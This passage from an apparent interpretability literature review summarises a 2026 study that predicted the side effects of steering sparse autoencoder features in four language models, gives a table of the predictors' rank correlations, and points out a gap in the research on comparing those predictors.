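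Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, made similar predictions for individual SAE features. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many SAE features in a later layer moved noticeably. The predictors included decoder geometry, co-activation, activation patterns and each feature's direct effect on word scores. Their rank correlations with the measured counts were:

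| Model | Geometry alone | All predictors except activation strength |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 |

In GPT-2, the best single predictor was how close a feature's nearest neighbours are to its decoder direction, while in Pythia and Llama it was the size of the feature's direct effect on word scores. The models also used different types of SAE, so Duan cannot separate the influence of the model from that of the SAE.

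No published study seems to have compared cosine, co-activation and subspace structure as predictors of the same side effects. Duan's predictors cover geometry and co-activation but do not include subspace structure as a separate family. Ong and colleagues computed subspace overlap only as a diagnostic and did not use co-activation as a predictor.
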